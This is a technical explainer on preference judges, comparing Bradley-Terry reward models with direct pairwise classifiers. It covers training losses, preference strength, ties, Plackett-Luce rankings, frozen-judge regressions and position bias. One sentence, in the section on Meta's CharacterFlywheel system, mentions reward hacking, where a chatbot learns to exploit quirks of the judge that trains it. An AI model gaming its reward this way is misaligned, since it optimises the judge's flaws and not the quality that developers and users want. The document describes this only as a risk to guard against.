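# Bradley-Terry judges and direct classifiers for predicting pairwise preferences

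## Preference judges and the data they learn from

A preference judge is a model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. The responses are usually a language model's answers to the same question, but the methods also work for images and anything else people can compare. Developers build judges because human preferences are slow and expensive to collect, and a judge can estimate them for responses no one has looked at.

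Preference judges commonly use one of two designs. A Bradley-Terry judge scores each response separately and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. A direct classifier takes both responses together and predicts which one is preferred, without scoring either. Both can learn from the same data, so they can be compared on how accurately they predict people's choices and how many labelled examples they need to do so.

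### Preference pairs and who labels them

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the response the labeller preferred. People find comparing easier than grading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the safer or more accurate of two. But the label is only relative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that both responses may be wrong. The chosen one is then just the less bad of the two.

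Many labels come from paid annotators, whom developers hire through data companies. Annotators see two responses and rate their preference on a scale, which might have five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or eight points with no tie. Most developers then keep only the direction of the preference and discard its strength. Some products also collect preferences from their users; ChatGPT, for example, has shown people two answers and let them pick one. Lambert estimates that collecting human data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, which helps explain why so little of it is public. One of the largest recent public collections, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), holds 40,476 samples.

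Some sources of labels are cheaper than human annotators. A developer can give a strong language model instructions, the prompt and both responses, and ask it which response is better. In some domains, correctness can determine the label, so a correct solution to a mathematics problem becomes the preferred response and an incorrect one the rejected response. Researchers who study judges also use simulated annotators, which are programs that assign every response a known "true" score and then pick a winner with a chosen amount of random error. This lets researchers set the noise in the labels, which they can't do with human annotators. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ran their experiments at six noise levels.

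Human labels are subjective judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which is very high agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But this figure was calculated after under-performing annotators, outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement had been removed, so it gives little idea of how often people agree in uncleaned data.

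The choice of pairs also affects what a judge learns. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a judge may learn coarse distinctions and miss subtle ones, such as whether an answer is true. If the two responses in a pair are nearly alike, the labels get noisy.

A trained judge has three main uses. It can evaluate systems by estimating how often one chatbot's answers would beat another's. It can pick the highest-scoring of several responses from a language model to show the user. It can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates responses and training makes the kinds that earn higher rewards more likely.

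*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that uses both designs to improve the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team at Meta trained a Bradley-Terry judge and a direct classifier on its own preference data, starting both from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used the Bradley-Terry scores to guide reinforcement learning. For evaluation, they computed win rates with both judges, partly to guard against reward hacking, where a chatbot learns to exploit the quirks of the judge used to train it.

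### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each item a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$, also called the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

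Suppose a judge scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the judge predicts that about 69 in 100 people would choose A.

To train the judge, developers look for the scores under which the labels they actually collected are most probable. In practice they minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs. For one pair the loss is

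$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

With the scores above, and using natural logarithms, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ if the labeller preferred A and $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$ if the labeller preferred B. Each label for A pushes the gap between the scores up, and each label for B pushes it down. The size of the push equals the probability the judge gave to the other outcome, which is 0.31 for an A label and 0.69 for a B label. If 69 people in 100 choose A, the 69 upward pushes of 0.31 balance the 31 downward pushes of 0.69, and the gap stays at 0.8. The loss therefore trains the judge to predict how likely each preference is, as well as which response wins.

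Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Add 10 to both, and 11.2 minus 10.4 is still 0.8; in general

$$(r_A + c) - (r_B + c) = r_A - r_B,$$

so a constant added to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Zhao proves a slightly stronger version, in which the constant may differ from one prompt to the next. When both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, as they usually do, the labels therefore never settle whether a score of 1.2 for a tax question beats a score of 0.9 for a poem.

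The Bradley-Terry loss does not enforce a common zero across prompts. A judge's scores can safely rank ten responses to one prompt, but a single cut-off across many prompts relies on the trained network having learned a common zero anyway. This weakens an advantage that people often claim for judges that score one item at a time. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, recommends them partly because their "absolute" scores suit thresholds and filters.

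### The direct classifier

A direct classifier also produces a number and passes it through the sigmoid, but the number belongs to the pair. Write it $s(A,B)$, and let $t$ be 1 if the labeller preferred A and 0 if the labeller preferred B. In the version that Nie and colleagues trained, the loss is

$$-\bigl(t\log\sigma(s(A,B)) + (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(s(A,B)))\bigr).$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classifiers. If $s(A,B) = r_A - r_B$, it becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, term for term, because $1-\sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes the Bradley-Terry loss as binary cross-entropy in which the positive class is the preferred response.

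Bradley-Terry judges and direct classifiers both minimise a classification loss, so it is a bit misleading to describe the choice as one between scoring and classifying. They differ in that only a Bradley-Terry judge must give each response its own score. Papers usually call the two designs "pointwise" and "pairwise", which can also confuse readers, since pointwise judges train on pairs too.

Whatever the data look like, swapping A and B turns a Bradley-Terry judge's probability of 0.69 into exactly 0.31, a property called antisymmetry. The judge's preferences are also transitive, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C. The differences in score add up too. If A scores 0.8 higher than B and B scores 0.5 higher than C, then A must score 1.3 higher than C, which gives a probability of 0.79 that A is preferred to C.

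These constraints don't apply to a direct classifier, which makes a separate prediction for each ordered pair and could in principle favour whichever response came first. Nie and colleagues randomly placed the better response first or second during training, so that position carried no information about the label. The lack of constraints might be useful if people's opinion of a response depends on what it is compared with, because a direct classifier can represent that dependence and a single score for each response cannot. However, a direct classifier cannot score a response on its own.

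Many direct classifiers are ordinary language models that write out their verdict, "A" or "B". Developers usually train them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights so that it outputs the correct label as text. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the correct text, so for a one-letter verdict it is again cross-entropy.

### Ranking a fixed list and scoring new responses

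The formula is much older than language models, and its inventors had a different purpose. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens more than once does not always give the same answer. He supposed that the perceived excellence of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The distance between two specimens on this scale can then be calculated from the share of judgments that favour one of them.

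The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed the version with the logistic function at the end of the 1920s, while rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which implies that the relative odds of picking one item over another do not depend on what other items are available. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) explains that Thurstone's scheme leads to the same formula if the fluctuations follow a double-exponential distribution instead of a normal one. Hamilton and colleagues report that the normal and logistic versions usually fit data almost equally well.

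Bradley came to paired comparisons through food tasting, where giving tasters two samples at a time helps because they tire quickly. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) works through a taste test of four variations of one product, with 372 comparisons. He writes the model with positive strengths $\pi = e^r$, so the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, which is equivalent to the earlier formula. The fitted strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Tasters chose the second variation over the first in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted model gives 115.9. Nobody compared the third variation with the fourth, but the fitted strengths give an estimated probability of $0.229/(0.229+0.143)$, or about 62%, that a taster would choose the third.

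This is the first use of the model, ranking a fixed list from many votes. Chatbot leaderboards work the same way. Sun and colleagues cite one that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million human votes, over 26,000 per model on average. *DSArena* (2026) ranks models that carry out data analysis and adds a term for users' tendency to favour one position on the screen. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys other applications, from sports to psychometrics.

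A second use is training a judge, where the items are now individual responses. A dataset of 40,000 pairs may contain 80,000 different responses, each of which appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own free score, the fit would push each winner infinitely far above its loser. It would also provide no score for new responses, which are the ones the developer cares about. A taste test has the same limitation, since the fitted strengths of four recipes can't be used to predict how a fifth would compare.

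The solution is to compute the score from features of the item. Sports analysts do this when they rate a new team by its line-up or funding. For text, the features are usually an embedding, the vector of numbers a language model uses to represent a passage. The judge learns one function from embeddings to scores, using every comparison in the dataset. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of the features, an idea that Sun and colleagues trace to Springall in 1973. The difference between two items' scores is then the same weighted sum of the differences between their features, and the judge can be fitted by ordinary logistic regression.

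### Measuring a judge

The scores have no absolute meaning, so developers have to test a judge on its predictions. The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs held out of training for which the judge correctly predicts which response was preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100% because people disagree. If opinion on every pair split 69 to 31, even a perfect judge would match a randomly chosen person's label only 69% of the time.

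Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated judge gives a response a 0.69 probability of being preferred, people choose that response about 69% of the time. A judge can be accurate but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, a judge that gave the response people chose a probability of 0.55 on every pair would have perfect accuracy but poor calibration.

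Sample efficiency is how accurate a judge becomes for a given number of labelled examples. Comparing two designs at a single dataset size can mislead, because one might be more accurate with 500 pairs but less accurate with 50,000. Experiments are more informative when they train both designs on several amounts of data and compare their accuracy at each.

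## How Bradley-Terry judges are built

A Bradley-Terry judge needs a function that takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. In most judges, that function is a large language model with a small change at its output. Another kind takes much less compute. It leaves an existing judge unchanged and fits a regression with a few thousand weights to the evaluations that judge writes.

### From a language model to a score

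A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers, and a final layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a judge, developers replace the final layer with a linear layer that has a single output, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes.

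The developer joins the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into one text and runs the model over it. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole response. The linear layer takes that last state, $h(x,y)$, and computes the score

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + a,$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $a$ is a constant, which cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other.

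During training, the same model scores the preferred and the rejected response separately, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, as before. Each update changes $w$ and usually the language model's weights too. The loss takes one line in Lambert's code. Preparing the data is fiddlier, because the code has to pad the shorter texts in each batch and then find the last real token in each text. Most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

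Bradley-Terry judges range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones generally perform better on new data. The starting model also matters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) got better results from the instruction-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than from either the base version or a model nearly five times as large.

The push on the gap between the scores is 0.05 if the preferred response already leads by 3, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0.95 if the preferred response trails by 3. The push is larger when the judge has the pair the wrong way round than when the scores are similar, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it as largest in the second case. A mislabelled pair can therefore do real damage, because a judge that was confidently right about it receives almost the full push in the wrong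 direction.

### Using the strength of a preference

This loss ignores how much better the annotator thought the preferred response was. Wang and colleagues had annotators choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which they coded as a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. Write $\Delta$ for the gap $r_A - r_B$, and suppose the annotator preferred A. There are two simple ways to put $m$ into the loss:

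$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The margin loss comes from the team behind Llama 2. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which scored higher than the other two in their tests. With a "much better" label, the three losses push on the gap as follows:

| Loss, with $m = 3$ | Push when the gap is 0.8 | Push when the gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|
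| Regular | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Margin | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | 0.93 | 0.05 |

The margin and scaled losses behave almost alike at a gap of 0.8. At a gap of 4, the margin loss still pushes the scores apart fairly strongly, because the gap exceeds the required margin by only 1. The scaled loss has no required margin. Wang and colleagues compare it to sampling the strong pairs more often, so that a "much better" pair counts as three ordinary ones.

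Scaling the loss changes what the judge's probabilities mean. Suppose 60 of 100 people find A slightly better and 40 find B much better. The regular loss is lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 0.60, the share of people who chose it. Under the scaled loss, the 40 votes for B count as 120, so the best probability for A is 60/180, or 0.33, and the judge picks B even though most people chose A. The probability no longer predicts how people will choose, though it may still be what a developer wants from a reward.

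A third approach turns strength into a target probability $p$, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest:

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

On a single pair, the regular loss keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ between the two scores grows. The loss with a target probability $p$ is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 for a target of 0.95 and 0.62 for a target of 0.65.

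Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, and that no account of how people grade stands behind them. Why should "much better" mean a margin of 3? They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. A set of thresholds divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each answer an annotator can give, and training learns the thresholds together with the scores. The probability of an answer is

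$$\sigma(\text{upper threshold} - \Delta) - \sigma(\text{lower threshold} - \Delta).$$

With five possible answers and thresholds at $-2$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $2$, a gap of 0.8 gives a 23% chance that the annotator calls A much better and a 34% chance that they call A slightly better. The chance is 21% for "about equal", 16% for B slightly better and 6% for B much better.

When the thresholds are learned and every training pair already falls in its correct interval, the fit can keep improving as the scores and thresholds grow together without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues add a regularisation term to keep these values finite. They report that the method predicts preference strength to within one grade about 85% of the time on new data.

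Their objection to the margin loss is a little too strong. In their own model, the probability that an annotator rates A better by at least a given grade is $\sigma(\Delta - \text{threshold})$, which is the expression inside the margin loss. So the margin loss does correspond to a model of grading, but it treats "slightly better" as meaning "slightly better or more". For the top grade, the two meanings are the same.

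None of these variants has become standard. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

### Ties

Sometimes an annotator has no preference. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this outcome, since its two probabilities always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues did not offer a tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences. Even so, 22% of samples ended in a tie, with the annotators' answers averaging roughly zero, and the team left those samples out of training.

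Ignoring ties can also produce false labels. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a widely used dataset. GPT-4 had scored two near-identical descriptions of the dancer Ninette de Valois's career 8.5 each, but the dataset still listed one as preferred and the other as rejected.

A simple way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win and half a loss. Chatbot leaderboards have done this, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). When a judge's training loss counts ties this way, each tie pulls the two scores together. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out that this works well for estimating strengths but breaks the model's statistical assumptions, so it is less suitable for estimating probabilities.

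Two older models give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that people can't perceive very small differences. In their model a person states a preference only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. This is ordinal regression with three answers and thresholds at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) observes.

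Davidson started in 1970 from Luce's axiom, and wanted the odds of A winning against B winning to stay equal to the ratio of their strengths. With strengths $\lambda = e^r$ and a parameter $\nu$ for how common ties are, his model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}.$$

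*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets the parameters so that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means $\alpha = \log 3$ in Rao and Kupper's model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's. With these values and a gap of 0.8, Rao and Kupper's model gives 43% for A, 13% for B and 44% for a tie. Davidson's gives 36%, 16% and 48%.

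The difference matters when a developer discards ties. Under Davidson's model, A wins 69% of the remaining comparisons, exactly the Bradley-Terry figure for a gap of 0.8, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry judge trained on them would learn the right gap. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 77% of them, so the same judge would learn a gap of about 1.18. If people have a threshold of perception, discarding ties makes the judge overstate how far apart responses are.

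Under Rao and Kupper's model, the training loss for a labelled win is $-\log\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)$, which is the margin loss with the same margin for every pair. The loss for a labelled tie is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, so it pushes unequal scores together.

Chen and colleagues tested both models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate judge. When they added near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO and labelled them as wins, translations and summaries got worse. They saw no such loss when they labelled the same pairs as ties and used the tie models. Guo and colleagues also used DPO, but they note that their version of Rao and Kupper's model could train a judge too. Lack of data is an obstacle. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no human-labelled dataset that included ties.

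### Rankings of several responses

An annotator can also rank several responses to one prompt, which yields many pairs. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent, because they reuse the same few responses. Lambert explains that when the InstructGPT team shuffled these pairs individually into the dataset, the judge overfitted. The team fixed this by putting all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses, so that a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with 6. This also saves computation, because nine responses can be scored once each and the scores reused for all 36 comparisons.

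The Plackett-Luce model handles the ranking as a whole. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If $r_1$ is the score of the top-ranked response and $r_K$ the score of the last, the probability of the ranking is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}.$$

If three responses have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and $-0.1$, the first is the top choice with probability 0.58, and the second beats the third with probability 0.62. The full ranking has probability $0.58 \times 0.62$, or about 0.36. With only two responses, the product has a single factor, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

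The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Lambert gives the Starling chatbots as an example of its use. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's solution for ties to rankings.

### A regression on a frozen judge

All the judges so far require training a language model, usually one with billions of weights. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model frozen. It prompts an existing judge, the base judge, for a written evaluation, or rationale, followed by a verdict. A small regression then predicts the human label from both. *SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) similarly adds a small trained component on top of one call to a frozen model.

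Sahoo and colleagues used two base judges: the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained for evaluation. They took the embedding of each rationale from the base judge's final layer. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the regression has about 4,100 weights.

They built two judges for preferences, which differ in what the base judge reads. For the BTL judge (Bradley-Terry-Luce), the base judge sees both responses, writes one rationale $e$ comparing them, and ends with "A" or "B". The probability it assigns to "A" as the next token is $p$. The BTL judge then computes

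$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Bigl(w\cdot\phi(e) + v\log\frac{p}{1-p} + c\Bigr),$$

where $\phi(e)$ is the embedding of the rationale. The term $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of the base verdict, and is positive when the base judge favours A. Training learns the weights $w$ and $v$ and the constant $c$.

For the BTL2 judge, the base judge sees one response at a time. It writes a separate rationale for each, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and gives each a positive score, $b_1$ and $b_2$, following a written rubric. The formula is the same, except that the difference $\phi(e_1) - \phi(e_2)$ replaces $\phi(e)$, and $p$ becomes $b_1/(b_1+b_2)$. This is the form in which Bradley wrote his model for the taste test, with the base judge's scores as the strengths. Its log-odds simplify to $\log(b_1/b_2)$, so

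$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Bigl(w\cdot\bigl(\phi(e_1)-\phi(e_2)\bigr) + v\log\frac{b_1}{b_2} + c\Bigr).$$

Suppose the base judge scores response A 4 and response B 3. The log-odds are $\log(4/3) = 0.29$, and with $v = 1$ and nothing else in the formula, A has a probability of 0.57. Suppose also that the embedding term is $-0.9$, because the rationale for A resembles those the base judge wrote about responses that people rejected. The total is then $-0.61$ and A's probability drops to 0.35, so the regression reverses the base judge's verdict.

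The logarithm makes a one-point lead count for more at the bottom of the scale. Scores of 2 and 1 give log-odds of 0.69, while 5 and 4 give 0.22. The logarithm also rules out scores of zero. A developer whose scale starts at 0 could add 1 to every score, but that would change the ratios and therefore the predictions.

Sahoo and colleagues fit both judges by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They set the penalty's strength by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a fifth of the training data and checking which strength gives the best predictions on it.

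### Which of the two is a Bradley-Terry model

If the constant $c$ is zero, BTL2 is exactly a Bradley-Terry model. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the terms inside the sigmoid separate into a part for each response:

$$w\cdot\phi(e_1) - w\cdot\phi(e_2) + v\log b_1 - v\log b_2 = \bigl(w\cdot\phi(e_1)+v\log b_1\bigr) - \bigl(w\cdot\phi(e_2)+v\log b_2\bigr).$$

Each response therefore has its own score,

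$$r = w\cdot\phi(e) + v\log b.$$

In the example, suppose the embedding contributes 0.2 to A's score and 1.1 to B's. A scores $0.2 + \log 4 = 1.59$ and B scores $1.1 + \log 3 = 2.20$, which gives the same gap of $-0.61$. With one more evaluation, the judge could compare a third response with both.

Like a fully trained judge's score, this score is a weighted sum of a language model's final-layer numbers. But here the numbers represent a rationale about the response, and training changes only the weights of the sum.

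BTL2's antisymmetry and transitivity depend on keeping one evaluation per response. Sahoo and colleagues sampled their rationales with a little randomness, so evaluating the same response again might produce a different rationale and score.

A non-zero $c$ shifts BTL2's predictions toward one position. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is $\sigma(c)$, which is 0.55 for $c = 0.2$. Each response still has its own score, and BTL2 belongs to a classical family of models that add an order effect to Bradley-Terry. The order effect is useful if annotators do favour one position. A developer who only wants to rank responses can fit the regression without the constant.

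The BTL judge's rationale discusses both responses together, so $\phi(e)$ cannot be divided into a part for A and a part for B. If the responses are swapped, the base judge has to write a new rationale, and the new total may not be the negative of the old one. Comparing three responses takes three rationales, and the resulting preferences may form a cycle. Despite its name, BTL is a direct classifier, because it is a logistic regression on features of the pair.

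Sahoo and colleagues also outline a Plackett-Luce version of BTL2 for more than two responses, which they did not test. It uses the raw score $b$ instead of its logarithm, so it doesn't reduce to the BTL2 formula when there are two responses. For the same weight, base scores of 4 and 3 would contribute 1 instead of 0.29. As written, it also ranks the training responses by the base judge's scores. This would train a judge to imitate the base judge, so they presumably meant to use the human ranking.

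### Why the base verdict is a feature

A regression could try to predict preferences from the embedding alone. Sahoo and colleagues include the base verdict so that the regression can always fall back on it. If $w = 0$, $v = 1$ and $c = 0$, the formula becomes

$$\sigma\Bigl(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr) = p,$$

which is the base judge's own probability. The best possible weights can therefore do no worse than the base judge, and training only has to learn a correction.

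The embedding allows the correction to change the order of responses. Without it, and with a positive $v$, the BTL2 score is $v\log b$, which always ranks responses as the base judge did. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) reports the same limit in experiments with 17 other ways of adjusting a judge's scores. Fourteen of them significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human judgments was 0.494 both before and after. BTL2 also draws on the rationale, so it can do more than recalibrate a score, despite the title of the 2026 journal version of Sahoo and colleagues' paper, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*.

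They prove that, with enough data, the trained judge's loss will very probably exceed the base judge's by no more than an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. That error may be large when there are thousands of weights and only a few hundred labels. In their tests, the BTL judge was slightly less accurate than its base judge on one dataset.

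The proof also assumes no penalty on large weights, but the trained judges had one. This penalty pulls $v$ and all the other weights towards 0. If it is very strong, the judge predicts $\sigma(c)$ for every pair, whatever the base verdict. A penalty on the distance between $v$ and 1 would instead pull the judge back towards the base verdict.

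## How judges that classify preferences directly are built

A direct classifier reads both responses together. Developers usually build one by adding a small classification layer to a language model or by fine-tuning the model to output its verdict as a letter. A third design, the win/loss classifier, also uses an ordinary classification loss in training, but it reads and scores each response separately.

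### Adding a classification layer

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced the design behind PairRM, a judge that later papers use as a baseline. Jiang, Ren and Lin wanted to pick the best of 11 chatbots' answers to the same question. Such answers are often nearly equal in quality, so they designed a judge that compares them directly.

The judge's input is a single text containing the prompt, response A and response B, with a marker token before each. An encoder, a language model in which every hidden state can depend on the whole input, processes this text, so the state at each response's marker can reflect both responses. The judge joins the state at the prompt's marker to the state at each response's marker, and a small network turns each combination into a score, $s_A$ or $s_B$. The difference $s_A - s_B$ measures the judge's confidence that A is better. These aren't Bradley-Terry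 scores, because $s_A$ can change when a different response replaces B.

Training treats each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether that response won. If the label favours A, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(s_A) - \log\sigma(-s_B).$$

The loss formula in Jiang and colleagues' paper has only the winner's term. A judge could bring that loss close to zero by giving every response a very high score, so they presumably meant the full cross-entropy.

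With the full loss, the difference $s_A - s_B$ is twice the log-odds that A wins. If 69 people in 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest at $s_A = 0.8$ and $s_B = -0.8$, because $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and $\sigma(-0.8) = 0.31$. Applying the sigmoid to the difference would give $\sigma(1.6) = 0.83$ instead of 0.69, so a developer who wants a probability has to halve the difference first.

Jiang and colleagues took their training labels from automatic measures of how closely each response resembled a reference answer. They found that five pairs per prompt were enough for decent results, although eleven responses form 55 pairs.

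### Training a language model to output a letter

The second design keeps the language model's own output layer. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, put the question and both responses in a prompt that asks which response is better, and train the model to output the correct letter as its next token. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log P(\text{correct letter} \mid \text{prompt}, A, B).$$

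They call the plain version of this judge GenRM and describe its loss as the standard supervised fine-tuning objective. In papers that compare judges, "SFT" usually refers to this design. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, use the term for a baseline in which they fine-tune the base judge itself on human labels. The term is slightly ambiguous, because developers also use supervised fine-tuning to train judges that write rationales.

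One advantage of the design is that a capable language model can already compare two responses when prompted, so fine-tuning starts from a working judge rather than from a new classification layer with random weights.

The judge's probability comes from the output layer, which gives every possible token a number called a logit. If the logits of "A" and "B" are $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the probability of "A", counting only those two tokens, is

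$$\frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}} = \sigma(\ell_A-\ell_B).$$

This looks just like the Bradley-Terry formula, but $\ell_A$ isn't a score for response A. Both logits come from the same hidden state $h$, which depends on both responses. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so their difference is too:

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = (w_{\text{“A”}} - w_{\text{“B”}})\cdot h.$$

A judge that outputs a letter is also a classifier with a linear layer on top. The main difference is that pretraining has already set the layer's weights.

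The loss covers the model's whole vocabulary, so it also trains the model to answer in the right format. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.60, "B" 0.27 and all other tokens 0.13. If A is the correct answer, the loss is $-\log 0.60 = 0.51$. Of this, $-\log 0.87 = 0.14$ comes from the probability given to tokens other than the two letters. The remaining 0.37 is the ordinary classification loss for a judge that gives A a probability of $0.60/0.87$, or 0.69.

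Taking only the most likely letter discards information, since a judge outputs "A" whether the probability of "A" is 0.51 or 0.99. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that taking the mean of a judge's distribution over verdicts consistently worked better than taking the most likely verdict.

This design also handles ties easily, because a tie can be a third class. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses an evaluation prompt that tells the judge to answer A, B or, for a tie, C. The training loss is still the negative log-probability of the correct letter. Unlike the Bradley-Terry extensions for ties, this design needs no assumption about how the chance of a tie depends on the gap between two scores. But the training data must include labelled ties so that the judge can learn when to predict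 one.

### Why the order of the responses matters

Unlike a Bradley-Terry judge, neither joint design is guaranteed to be antisymmetric. Jiang and colleagues trace the problem to position embeddings, which encode where each token is in the text and so make "A then B" a different input from "B then A". Chat models have a further asymmetry, because the hidden states for the second response can draw on the first response, but not the other way round. Pretrained models may also start out favouring one position. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) report in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that this bias is often significant.

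Suppose a judge gives A a 0.80 probability of being the preferred response when A comes first. When B comes first, it gives B 0.55, which leaves A with 0.45. The judge picks the first response both times.

If the preferred response always came first during training, a judge could reach zero loss by always choosing the first response, without learning anything about quality. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the responses, as Nie and colleagues did. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) does the same.

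A stricter remedy is to include every pair twice, once in each order, with the label flipped to match. Pahikkala, Viljanen and colleagues (2015) call the swapped copies "virtual examples" in *Spectral Analysis of Symmetric and Anti-Symmetric Pairwise Kernels*. With both orders in the data, the best possible classifier is antisymmetric, though a real network might only be approximately so.

Xu and colleagues go further. Their judge answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one response is better than the other. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and add a penalty for inconsistency,

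$$\zeta\,\bigl(P(\text{yes}\mid A,B) - P(\text{no}\mid B,A)\bigr)^2,$$

where the second probability comes from the swapped question. The two would be equal for a consistent judge. In the example they are 0.80 and 0.45. With $\zeta = 0.1$, the value in their experiments, the penalty is only 0.012. They kept it small on purpose, to let the judge retain some difference between the positions.

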